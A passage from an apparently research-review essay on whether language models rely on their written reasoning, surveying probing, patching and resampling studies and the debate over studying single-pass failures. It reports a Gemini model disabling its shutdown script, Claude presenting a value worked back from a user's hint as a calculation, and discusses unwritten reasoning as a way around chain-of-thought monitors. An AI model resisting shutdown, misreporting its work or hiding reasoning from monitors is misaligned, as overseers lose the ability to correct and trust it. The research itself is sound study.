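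*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* studies how models solve a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The 20- and 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS models solve it about 95% of the time, and they often check their own moves in writing as they work. The researchers corrected some of the models' incorrect checks and corrupted some of the correct ones, and found that these changes affected the accuracy of the final solution.

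The same study looked for the source of this checking inside the network. The GPT-OSS models have mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A small set of experts had a strong causal effect on whether the model checked its work, and the researchers could use those experts' outputs to make it check. These results are good evidence against the view that the text merely explains a settled answer. But a check mainly determines what the model tries next, so it plays a different role from a stored number.

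### Replacing a sentence with one the model might have written

An edited solution contains something that the model didn't write and perhaps never would have. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by letting the model supply the alternative itself. To measure the importance of a sentence S in a finished solution, they proceed as follows:

1. Cut the solution off just before S and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
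2. Keep only the runs in which the sentence that takes the place of S has a clearly different meaning.
3. Cut the solution off just after S and let the model continue another 100 times.
4. Compare the final answers of the two groups.

The measure of importance is

importance(S) = D<sub>KL</sub>(answers without S ‖ answers with S),

where D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two groups give the same answers equally often. Suppose a problem attracts only two answers, 19 and 20, and the model reaches 19 in 80% of runs with the sentence and in 30% without it. The importance is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

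Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. The most important sentences set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step. Sentences that carried out calculations mattered less.

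In a simpler test, the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once. This gave a different ranking, with calculations changing the answer most. Both results make sense for one of their problems, which asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, for a total of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. A sentence that proposes converting the number to decimal and checking would make a final answer of 19 much more likely, although a model forced to answer right after that sentence couldn't yet give it. The calculation that follows would let the model answer correctly at once, but once the model has the plan, it will probably do that calculation anyway.

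Resampling is thus better suited to finding sentences that decide which route the model takes than sentences that store results. If a model needs 7 × 8 and researchers remove "7 × 8 = 56", the model will usually write 56 again a little later. The removed sentence then appears unimportant, even though a later pass reads the number. *Thought Branches* (2025) addresses this by measuring how persistently the content of a removed sentence comes back, and by calculating importance from runs in which it never does.

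Another test by Bogdan and colleagues is closer to the question of storage. They kept the text the same but blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, then measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. This captures only direct use of the sentence, whereas resampling also includes its effect through the text written after it. The two methods agreed in 19 of the 20 solutions, but only loosely. The correlation averaged 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking attention also puts the network in a state that does not occur in normal use, so this disruption may cause part of the measured change.

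Observing attention gives weaker evidence. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports that models of this kind attend strongly to their written reasoning when they answer, but as with the written counts in Xue and colleagues' study, this doesn't show that the answers depend on the reasoning.

### Looking for the answer before the steps

If a model has settled its answer before writing, a probe should be able to find that answer at the end of the question. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. The problems were short chains of sums, like the one for A and B above, in which every value is a single digit. Given three solved examples that showed which steps to write, the models got nearly every problem right.

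The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that 2 + 3 makes 5. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes before the written steps began predicted A with 18% accuracy and B with 51%. During the steps, probes predicted both with at least 97% accuracy, typically a few tokens before the model wrote the value.

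The 51% for B suggests that the model had made some progress on the easier sum while reading the question. It had made little progress on A, which depends on B. All nine models showed this pattern. When the problem included an extra variable that the answer didn't require, its value never became reliably readable, so the model apparently didn't work it out.

Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to find which part of the text the final answer comes from. They ran the problem A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, whose answer is 7, and saved its activations. They then ran A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3, whose answer is 6, and replaced its activations with the saved ones, one equation and four layers at a time. Replacing activations in the written steps strongly affected Qwen2.5-7B's answer, while replacing them in the question had little effect.

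The effects also followed the order of the working. The written value of B depended on the written equation for B just before it, and the final sum depended on the most recent place where the text gave B's value. This would be expected if the text stores results. A limitation of the experiment's design is that the researchers supplied the usual steps as text in every run, so the question could influence the answer only directly, and not by changing what the model wrote. The result shows that a model given both the question and the working reads the working.

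In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about a more varied set of twelve tasks, from common-sense questions to competition mathematics. They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on these tasks. Their probe is a small nonlinear network, so it can find information that a linear probe would miss.

Their clearest result comes from a task called Parity, in which the model has to say whether a given digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a list. Parity is well suited to this purpose because a partial count gives no hint of the answer, which can still change with the very last digit. The models scored close to chance when they answered directly. When they counted in writing, the probe gave the correct answer these average probabilities:

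| Position in the written count | Trained 7-billion-parameter model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-to-last digit | 51% | 52% |
| After the second-to-last digit | 51% | 51% |
| After the last digit | 97% | 94% |

The whole list was in the prompt from the beginning, so a model able to work out the answer internally could have done so before it started counting in writing. But there was no sign of the answer until the model had finished the written count. In another task, the model had to determine whether two points in a network are connected, and the answer again became readable only once the model had traced a whole path or loop.

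By contrast, the probe could often predict the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and on MMLU, both of which depend mostly on knowledge. On almost all tasks, these early predictions were less accurate than the model's own direct answers, but they were good enough to identify questions that didn't need the reasoning steps. When the probe was confident within the first five tokens, Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B skip the reasoning and answer directly. This happened for 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no Parity questions, and it lowered overall accuracy by 0.03 points.

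Probes can give false positives and false negatives. A probe could predict the length of the Parity models' reasoning in advance, which could indicate planning, but it may only have picked up the length of the list, since longer lists take longer to count. Predictions were poor on the task about connected points, where the amount of reasoning doesn't depend on prompt length in this way. A probe can also miss an answer that is present in an unfamiliar form. That seems less likely here because linear and nonlinear probes agree, and the models also fail at Parity when they have to answer directly.

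### Moving activations into a direct answer

Patching can also test whether writing out a solution produces activations that would make the writing unnecessary. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran each of 1,319 GSM8K problems twice, first with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and then with one that asked for only the final number. They saved the activations at every token the model wrote in the first run. They then copied a single saved vector into the last position of the second prompt, at the same layer, and let the model generate up to 400 tokens. They repeated this for every written token and about half of the layers.

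Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with written steps and 8.7% without them. With patching, at least one vector led to the correct answer for 99.5% of the problems, including nearly all of those the model got wrong with written steps. This could suggest that the network had contained the solutions all along.

The figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because a solution of 100 tokens gives well over a thousand vectors to try and only one has to work. Mehrafarin and colleagues also replaced the copied vector in about 65,000 successful patches with a random one of the same length, and the model still reached the right answer in 20.7% of cases. A random vector contains no solution, so it probably helped by disrupting the instruction to answer directly.

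What the model wrote after a patch supports this explanation:

| Output after the patch | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 62.5% |
| Equations only | 51.8% |
| Shortened reasoning | 36.6% |
| Only the final answer | 10.8% |

Most of the successful patches worked by getting the model to write out its reasoning instead of answering directly. When it still gave just a number, it did little better than the 8.7% it scored without patching. In one example, the original solution calculated how long 720 grams of food would last at 120 grams a day, but didn't account for all three cats. Patching in a vector copied from the word "need" made the model write "720 grams / (3 cats × 120 grams/day)" in the direct run and get two days. The model calculated the 2 in writing after the patch, so the vector didn't have to contain it.

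The location of the useful vectors also fits this. Patches from the first quarter of the written solution succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter, although the last quarter contains most of the results. Vectors from verbs worked more than twice as often as vectors from the results of sums. When the researchers allowed fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, which left hardly any room for reasoning, vectors from the end of the solution worked best, but only when the researchers tried at least 50 locations. A vector that carries the answer itself is therefore apparently hard to find.

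Mehrafarin and colleagues suggest that full written reasoning may not always be the best way to solve such problems, since strong reasoning can persist in the model's internal states. I think their results are evidence against this suggestion.

 What the patches mostly transferred was a tendency to write, and the writing then produced the answer.

### An explanation that doesn't match the computation

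The reasoning a model writes can differ completely from the computation that produces its answer. In the same study as the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other used only the last digits and found that 6 + 9 ends in 5. A total in the low to mid nineties that ends in 5 must be 95.

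When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Nothing in the traced computation resembled this. The model presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to do addition separately.

The model wrote its explanation after the 95, so the explanation couldn't have contributed to that answer. This isn't true of all written reasoning. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, later passes could have read the 15 and the carried 1. Written steps like these can accurately show which results a model used without showing how it computed each one, such as how a single pass arrived at 15.

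Steps written before the answer can also mislead. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model had to evaluate an expression that multiplies the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It can't compute that cosine on its own, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The trace showed that the model worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, the trace matched the written steps.

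### When the test changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues raise a more general objection to tests that alter the text. A model may normally rely on a written number but stop relying on it when the altered number looks wrong. The step would then seem not to matter, but only because the alteration caused the model to use other information instead.

Kang and colleagues found two signs of this in GPT-OSS-20B, both at the step where the model adds the tens. First, they left the written number unchanged and patched its activations one layer at a time. The model mostly used the altered number when they patched layers 5 to 19, but kept the original sum when they patched earlier or later layers. They suggest that the early layers check the text for errors and would miss a change made after that check. Patches in the last layers probably come too late to affect the answer.

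The second experiment concerned attention. They recorded where the attention heads looked in 20 ordinary problems, then forced the model to use the same attention patterns on problems with an altered number:

| Attention on problems with an altered number | Model followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from other altered problems | 14.7% |
| Fixed to patterns from ordinary problems | 73.3% |

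The middle row is a control showing that fixing the attention doesn't by itself make the model follow the altered number. With its ordinary attention, the model used the written number about three-quarters of the time, so the usual test had greatly underestimated how much the model relies on this step.

The evidence covers one step of one simple task, and most other steps showed the effect less strongly. Kang and colleagues doubt that harder problems are less prone to the effect, because even if the model has no other easy way to reach the answer, each step may still be easy enough to redo.

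Their objection mainly weakens negative results, including Jia and Mu's 3.9% on GSM8K and the 39.3% from their own first experiment. Positive results are safer, but an intervention can still activate a route the model doesn't normally use. Methods that insert no errors avoid most of this problem. Xu and colleagues only read the activations of models that were reasoning normally, and *Thought Anchors* uses replacement sentences that come from the model itself.

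### Steps that the answer needs

For tasks where direct answers are close to chance, the evidence favours the idea that the model stores results in the text and reads them in later passes. Parity is the best example because the answer is absent until the count is complete. Kudo and colleagues provide causal evidence by patching on sums where they could follow each value from one equation to the next. On easy questions, such as three-digit sums or common-sense questions, the model can often reach the answer another way, and the written steps may contribute little.

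The two strongest pieces of evidence have different limitations. Xu and colleagues showed when the answer to a Parity question appears, but didn't alter the written count to check that the model reads it. Kudo and colleagues did intervene, but only on problems with at most three sums, in a format set by the prompt. Neither study compared the written steps with filler of the same length, which would distinguish the effect of storing results from the effect of having extra positions.

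None of these studies tested letter counting, long multiplication or two-hop recall, and most used open models with at most 34 billion parameters. The largest commercial models write far longer and more repetitive reasoning, so a result may appear in many places and changing one may have no effect. A suitable experiment on counting the r's in "strawberry" would change "r (two)" to "r (three)" in the middle of the model's spelling, fix the model's attention to the pattern from an unaltered run, and check whether its final count is four.

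## The case for and against studying single-pass failures

Researchers have learned a good deal about why language models that answer immediately miscount letters, multiply long numbers incorrectly and fail to link two facts. But many people now use models that write out their reasoning first and get such problems right, which raises the question of whether the explanations still matter.

### An argument in three premises

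The case against these studies rests on three premises:

1. Models in everyday use solve these tasks with written steps.
2. The written steps explain why they succeed.
3. A mechanism that researchers find in direct answers need not operate when the model writes steps.

If all three are true, the studies seem to explain a way of answering that matters little.

Satariyan and colleagues state the second premise when they explain why they trained their multiplication network on bare answers. Once the network writes its working, they say, there is "nothing left to find inside the network". They took this as a reason to study direct answers, where the carry stays hidden. Combined with the first premise, it is a reason not to study them, because the models people use would do the interesting part in text that anyone can read.

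### Direct answers in everyday use

The first premise is largely true of the three tasks as people usually pose them. The leading commercial models reason by default, so they rarely count the r's in "strawberry" without reasoning first. Many open models can still run with or without reasoning. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve pairs of thinking and non-thinking modes, and most pairs were a single model with thinking switched on or off.

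Models also rely on counts and other results they haven't worked out in writing when nobody has asked a question. For example, a model may write that a report "lists seven complaints" without first going through them in its text. Even a reasoning model writes out steps for only some of its claims.

Models are also getting better at answering directly, though more slowly than at solving problems with written steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) extends Greenblatt's measure, which is how long a problem takes humans when a model solves it 50% of the time, to 43 benchmarks. For direct answers, this time doubles about once a year. An earlier study found that it doubled every 182 days for software tasks that models carry out with written reasoning. At those rates, it would grow about 4-fold in two years for direct answers and about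 16-fold for the software tasks. The comparison is rough because the two trends come from different kinds of task.

Redwood Research concludes that most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. That supports the first premise, since the gap between written reasoning and direct answering is widening. But direct answering has also improved. On Greenblatt's generated arithmetic, the direct scores of OpenAI's models rose from 6.7% for GPT-3.5 to 25.0% for GPT-5.2.

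This progress is also a problem for the studies. Researchers usually need months to explain why a small model fails, and the explanation may be no help in understanding a later model that gets the answer right.

### What written steps leave to the network

The second premise is only partly true, because a forward pass produces each token of the written reasoning, and so each step is itself a direct answer to a smaller question. When a model spells out "strawberry", a single pass has to produce the letter that follows s-t-r. When the model writes 1234 × 8 = 9,872, it computes those digits without writing any intermediate steps. When it writes that John Lennon performed "Imagine", it recalls that fact directly.

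Satariyan and colleagues' remark is right in the sense that a reader can see the carry in the written working, but the network still has to compute the carry before writing it.

Shan and colleagues found a case in which written reasoning omits something the network tracks. They scattered between 1 and 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count them. In thinking mode, the models listed the records one by one. Interventions on the activations suggested that the network kept an internal running count of the items even when the list was unnumbered.

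The final result also depends on how well the network performs each step. When one of Nvidia's Nemotron models used written reasoning to find five records, it scored 100% with a 1,000-token passage but only 33% with a 20,000-token one. Shan and colleagues suggest that each retrieval is more likely to fail in a longer passage. Failures then compound, as they did in Sinha and colleagues' long sums. If failures are independent, raising the failure rate per record from 1% to 5% lowers the chance of finding every record in a list of 20 from 82% to 36%.

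*LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a paper on a coding model with looped layers, similarly reports that written reasoning and an extra loop each helped, and that together they helped more than the sum of their separate gains. The paper attributes this to the text breaking the problem into steps while the loop improves the computation behind each step. However, the reasoning version had additional training, so the loop may not account for all of the extra gain.

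Forward passes also choose which step comes next. Neel Nanda and colleagues' Google DeepMind essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin that compared a reasoning model with a base model. The models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and revisit earlier work. If the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model continued reasonably well. They then let the base model write the solution and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. Much of that advantage therefore came from learning when to take steps that the base model could already perform.

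*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) rejects the second premise. It compares three hypotheses about what drives reasoning: the written text, the network's hidden states, or the amount of sequential computation. It favours the hidden states, partly because written reasoning is often an inaccurate report and because models can reach an answer before they state it. It presents this as a working hypothesis that may not apply to every task. The Parity experiments support that caution, because no answer was readable until the model had finished its written count.

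Even if the hypothesis is right, it gives little support to studies of direct answers. It concerns the hidden states that occur while the model is writing, and forcing the model to answer directly may produce quite different ones.

### Disabling the same component in both modes

The third premise is an empirical claim, and researchers could check it for one mechanism at a time. A transfer test would have three steps:

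1. Find attention heads or neurons that direct answers depend on, and confirm that disabling them does more damage than disabling the same number at random.
2. Disable the same components while the model writes out its steps on the same problems.
3. Repeat this with random components, and check on an unrelated task that the model can still write sensible text.

For each mode, the researcher would then calculate

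specific loss = accuracy lost with the chosen components disabled − accuracy lost with random ones disabled.

A large specific loss in both direct answers and written reasoning would mean that they share the component. A loss only in direct answers would support the premise for that component. Checking where the written working goes wrong would also help. If a component handles carries, disabling it should cause errors in the steps that involve a carry and leave the rest intact.

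Three experiments come close to this test, though none of them covers letter counting or long multiplication.

The earliest work concerns retrieval heads, which are attention heads that copy information from a long text into the answer. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified them by hiding a sentence in a long document and asking a question that the sentence answers. Disabling 50 of them, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's score on such questions below 50. *DeCoRe* (2024) then disabled retrieval heads in Llama 3 8B and tested it on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require combining several facts. When the model answered directly from memory, disabling 100 heads lowered its score from 7.41 to 5.63. Scores also fell when the model wrote out its steps. With the source passages in the prompt, disabling only the top 20 heads made written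 reasoning score lower than direct answering.

These components matter in both modes, and perhaps more in written reasoning, where the model has to keep going back to the passages. But copying from a text is a general skill, so the result is weak evidence about how a model links two facts from memory. The heads may also be less general than they look. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) cites evidence that heads chosen by their copying behaviour carry over poorly to other domains.

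Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) ran the experiment closest to the transfer test in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They examined how four open models recall facts, such as a country's capital, across question forms including open, multiple-choice, true-or-false and two-hop. For each fact and form, they searched for a small set of attention heads and neurons that the model needs to recall that fact in that form but doesn't need for anything else.

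They found such sets consistently. In one 7-billion-parameter model, disabling the set for a country's official language cut accuracy on the matching form of the question by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other forms, and on other facts in the same form, fell by at most 8%. So a mechanism may not carry over even from one kind of direct answer to another.

When Elhelo and colleagues disabled the set for the form in question, written reasoning let the models recover most of what they had lost. That supports the third premise, since the component that a direct answer needed was no longer essential. But disabling the sets for the *other* forms degraded written answers more than direct ones. When reasoning in writing, the models apparently recalled the fact by routes that the researchers had found in direct answers to differently worded questions.

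The search penalised any component that affected the same fact in another form, so it was designed to avoid shared components. Its results therefore show that specialised components exist, but not that the forms have little in common.

Still, the result means that researchers who want to explain written reasoning can directly study the question that the written step answers. For letter counting, that question is which letter comes next in a partly spelled word, since the written version never requires the model to produce the whole count at once.

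Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, ran the test in the opposite direction. They started from heads that carried useful signals during written reasoning, and disabled them in all modes. The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the 32 problems were short arithmetic stories. They also gave it the same sums as bare equations:

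| Heads disabled | Bare equation | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 31% | 66% |
| Selected from written reasoning | 9% | 13% | 0% |
| The same number at random | 34% | 16% | 38% |

The most interesting result is for bare equations, where intervening on the selected heads made the model fail 8 of the 11 it had solved, while doing the same to random heads made it fail none. For direct answers to the stories, the selected heads had hardly more effect than random ones, since 13% and 16% differ by a single problem.

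The heads may also not be specific to arithmetic. Disabling them sometimes made the model omit the phrase that introduces its answer, or confuse the problem with the worked example in the prompt. In another control, disabling heads that reacted strongly to random activations was often about as harmful. Dura and colleagues describe the heads as general support for reasoning. This is weak evidence, from a very small model, that the two modes share mechanisms.

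The counting experiment by Shan and colleagues provides the best evidence for the third premise. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, some attention heads attended to all the records at once. Disabling 32 of these heads changed the count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, while disabling random heads changed it by 4.0%, so the direct answer depended on them. When the model wrote a list, heads instead concentrated on the next record to be listed.

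The internal counts differed just as much. On passages with ten records, Shan and colleagues used an activation to predict how many records the model had passed so far, and they were right 46% of the time for direct answers and 98% of the time for written lists. The blurred count that seems to explain the errors in direct answers was therefore absent when the model wrote a list. Much the same pathway appeared with thinking mode off if the prompt asked for a list, so it comes from writing the items down and doesn't require thinking mode.

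Shan and colleagues selected the heads separately for direct and written counting, and the same head could spread its attention in one mode and focus it in the other. Only a transfer test can show whether the two modes depend on the same heads. But even a complete account of how the model miscounts when it answers directly would not explain how it counts correctly in writing.

These results suggest that whether a mechanism carries over from a single pass to written reasoning depends on what it does. Components that fetch a piece of information seem to be useful in both modes, although the wording of the question affects which ones the model uses. Components that combine many pieces at once are less likely to matter when the model writes, because it does the combining in the text instead. Studies of the three tasks have mostly looked at components that combine information, so they are less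 likely to help explain written reasoning.

### Four things a study might explain

The argument against these studies judges them by whether they explain how models in use solve the same tasks. That is only one of four things that a study of direct failures might inform us about:

- **The single step:** how one pass does the small piece of work that a written step requires.
- **The limit of unwritten reasoning:** how much a model can work out before it writes anything.
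- **How training fails:** why a network doesn't learn a solution that it could represent.
- **The deployed system:** why a model in normal use gives the answers it does.

The three tasks are not equally useful for each purpose:

| | Letter counting | Multiplication | Two-hop recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | Some use, for spelling | Some use, for small sums and products | Some use, for recalling one fact |
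| Limit of unwritten reasoning | Little use | Useful, but only for arithmetic | Most useful |
| How training fails | Useful | Most useful | Useful |
| Deployed system | Little use | Little use | Some use |

None of the tasks is especially good for studying a single written step, because the failures mostly occur where the model combines several pieces. For example, the finding that late layers override a correct letter count concerns a total that written reasoning builds up gradually. Research on how a network learns the spelling of its tokens is more relevant to a single step. For multiplication, the rules of thumb that pretrained models use on short sums are probably closer to a written step than the mechanism of a network that multiplies four-digit numbers in a single pass.

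Two-hop recall is the best measure of how much a model can work out without writing, because each extra fact adds a step that depends on the last. Multiplication can also be made gradually harder, but special training lets even a tiny model multiply nine-digit numbers directly, so an ordinary model's limit may mostly reflect how much it has practiced arithmetic. Letter counting is the least informative of the three, because the model may have memorized the count for that word.

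Multiplication is the best case for studying training because researchers know that a solution exists, have seen ordinary training miss it, and can fix the problem with a small change. The work on two-hop recall is nearly as good, but it relies heavily on small networks and invented facts. Letter counting is useful mainly as a contrast with tracking line length, which models do learn to do.

A deployed model can spell out a word or use a calculator when someone asks it to count or multiply. Two-hop recall is more likely to come up without warning. For example, a model drafting a biography may need a fact about "the singer's second wife" in the middle of a sentence, and it will probably not stop to write down who she was.

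### Unwritten reasoning and oversight

Another of Greenblatt's reasons for measuring direct ability is oversight. People increasingly oversee models by reading their written reasoning or having another model check it. This works only to the extent that a model needs to write its reasoning down. A model's ability to answer directly is a rough guide to what it could do without leaving any reasoning to read.

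On this view, the conclusion would be false even if all three premises were true. It doesn't matter that the model normally writes its steps, because the purpose is to find out what it could do without writing them. Redwood Research's slow but steady trend is informative for the same reason. But this is mainly an argument for measuring direct ability, which a benchmark can do without explaining the mechanism. An explanation would help if it could predict when the ability will improve, but research on the three tasks has rarely tried to make such predictions.

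Balesni and colleagues began their two-hop experiments with the same concern about oversight, but ended up sceptical of the task. Their models failed to combine two invented facts, which on its own would suggest that overseers can rely on seeing such reasoning written down. The models' successes when one fact was real suggest the opposite. The researchers warn that spurious successes come from memorised answers and shortcuts, and spurious failures from training conditions that no commercial model experiences.

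They therefore suggest that researchers who care about oversight may need to move beyond two-hop questions as a toy model of reasoning. They propose an end-to-end test that directly measures whether oversight works. One model attempts a realistic task that may include something harmful, while another reads its reasoning and tries to catch the harmful part.

This is good advice for anyone who wants to know whether a particular system can be overseen today. It is less relevant to other uses of two-hop questions, such as studying how networks store facts. An end-to-end test can also show only that the reader caught the model this time, not how close the model is to managing without written steps. Measurements of direct ability over many kinds of question, like Redwood Research's, may give an earlier warning.

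### How researchers choose what to study

Interpretability researchers have been arguing more generally about what to study, in large part because of reasoning models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now prefers problems clearly connected to the safety of advanced AI, and checks its progress on "proxy tasks", measurable problems in current models that stand in for the real goal. It lists the computation of reasoning models among the most promising subjects. It leaves out toy models and very small language models because their quirks may not generalise, and asks for a stronger justification for studying them.

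A companion essay by the same Google DeepMind team, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (2025), makes the strongest case against focusing on single passes. According to the essay, most interpretability methods implicitly focus on one forward pass and don't generalise to reasoning models. The essay illustrates the difficulty with a model that writes fifty sentences on a wrong approach to a mathematics problem, writes "Wait", and finds its mistake. The model then writes forty sentences on a better approach, reaches an answer, checks it, and restates it.

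When a model reasons in writing, it is hard to know which of the thousands of passes to examine. The pass that produces the final answer probably just copies it from the reasoning. The pass that first produced the answer may only have combined the last two sentences of working. The hard part may have been noticing the mistake or thinking of the second approach, which happened elsewhere in the text.

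The scale of the computation adds to the problem. By the essay's estimate, a model with about 50 layers can perform around 100 sequential steps in one pass, but around 100,000 while writing a 1,000-token solution. Attribution graphs also assume that later layers can't affect earlier ones, which stops being true once the model takes its own output as input.

The team doesn't consider the problem hopeless and suggests that researchers might be able to identify the few passes that matter and study those with the usual tools. Knowing how to analyse one pass would then still be valuable. But those passes would come from actual reasoning, and the pass a model uses when forced to answer a question about "strawberry" without reasoning might not resemble any of them.

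The team also found that reading a model's written reasoning can make it unnecessary to look inside the network. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, the researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. After they clarified the prompt, the model always allowed the shutdown.

Leo Gao argues the other side in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can be slow and misleading. A full mechanistic account is more like using a debugger, which can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI to look very different from current models, so a method that works for reasons nobody understands may stop working without warning. An understanding of why it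 works is more likely to carry over.

The best defence of studying something like a two-layer network that multiplies is that it is small enough to explain almost completely, and researchers can test the explanation strictly. Gao reports that in 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a small language model. Gao's team has since trained models in which explaining behaviours of similar complexity takes only about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao hopes that patterns found in small models will recur in larger ones, but concedes that a full understanding of neural networks may be impossible.

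The case for studying the three tasks depends mainly on whether those patterns recur in large models. So far, the only evidence that large models multiply the way the small networks do is that one or two of the large models make similar errors.

The two sides agree more than their essays' titles suggest. Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and wants part of the field to continue it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it. One reader replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that choosing projects by their expected impact steers people away from important science. A critic of Gao's essay called complete understanding unattainable but still wanted the research to continue, partly because it is more likely to apply to very different systems. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*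 (2025), a response to both essays, argues that each gets something important right and misses something else.

Google DeepMind's criteria don't exclude direct failures in large current models, and Greenblatt has called for research into how such models solve surprisingly hard mathematics problems in one pass. The criteria require a prediction about behaviour that could prove wrong, and a transfer test would provide one. For example, someone who believes they have found the component that handles carries in a large model could predict which lines of a written multiplication will go wrong when they disable that component.
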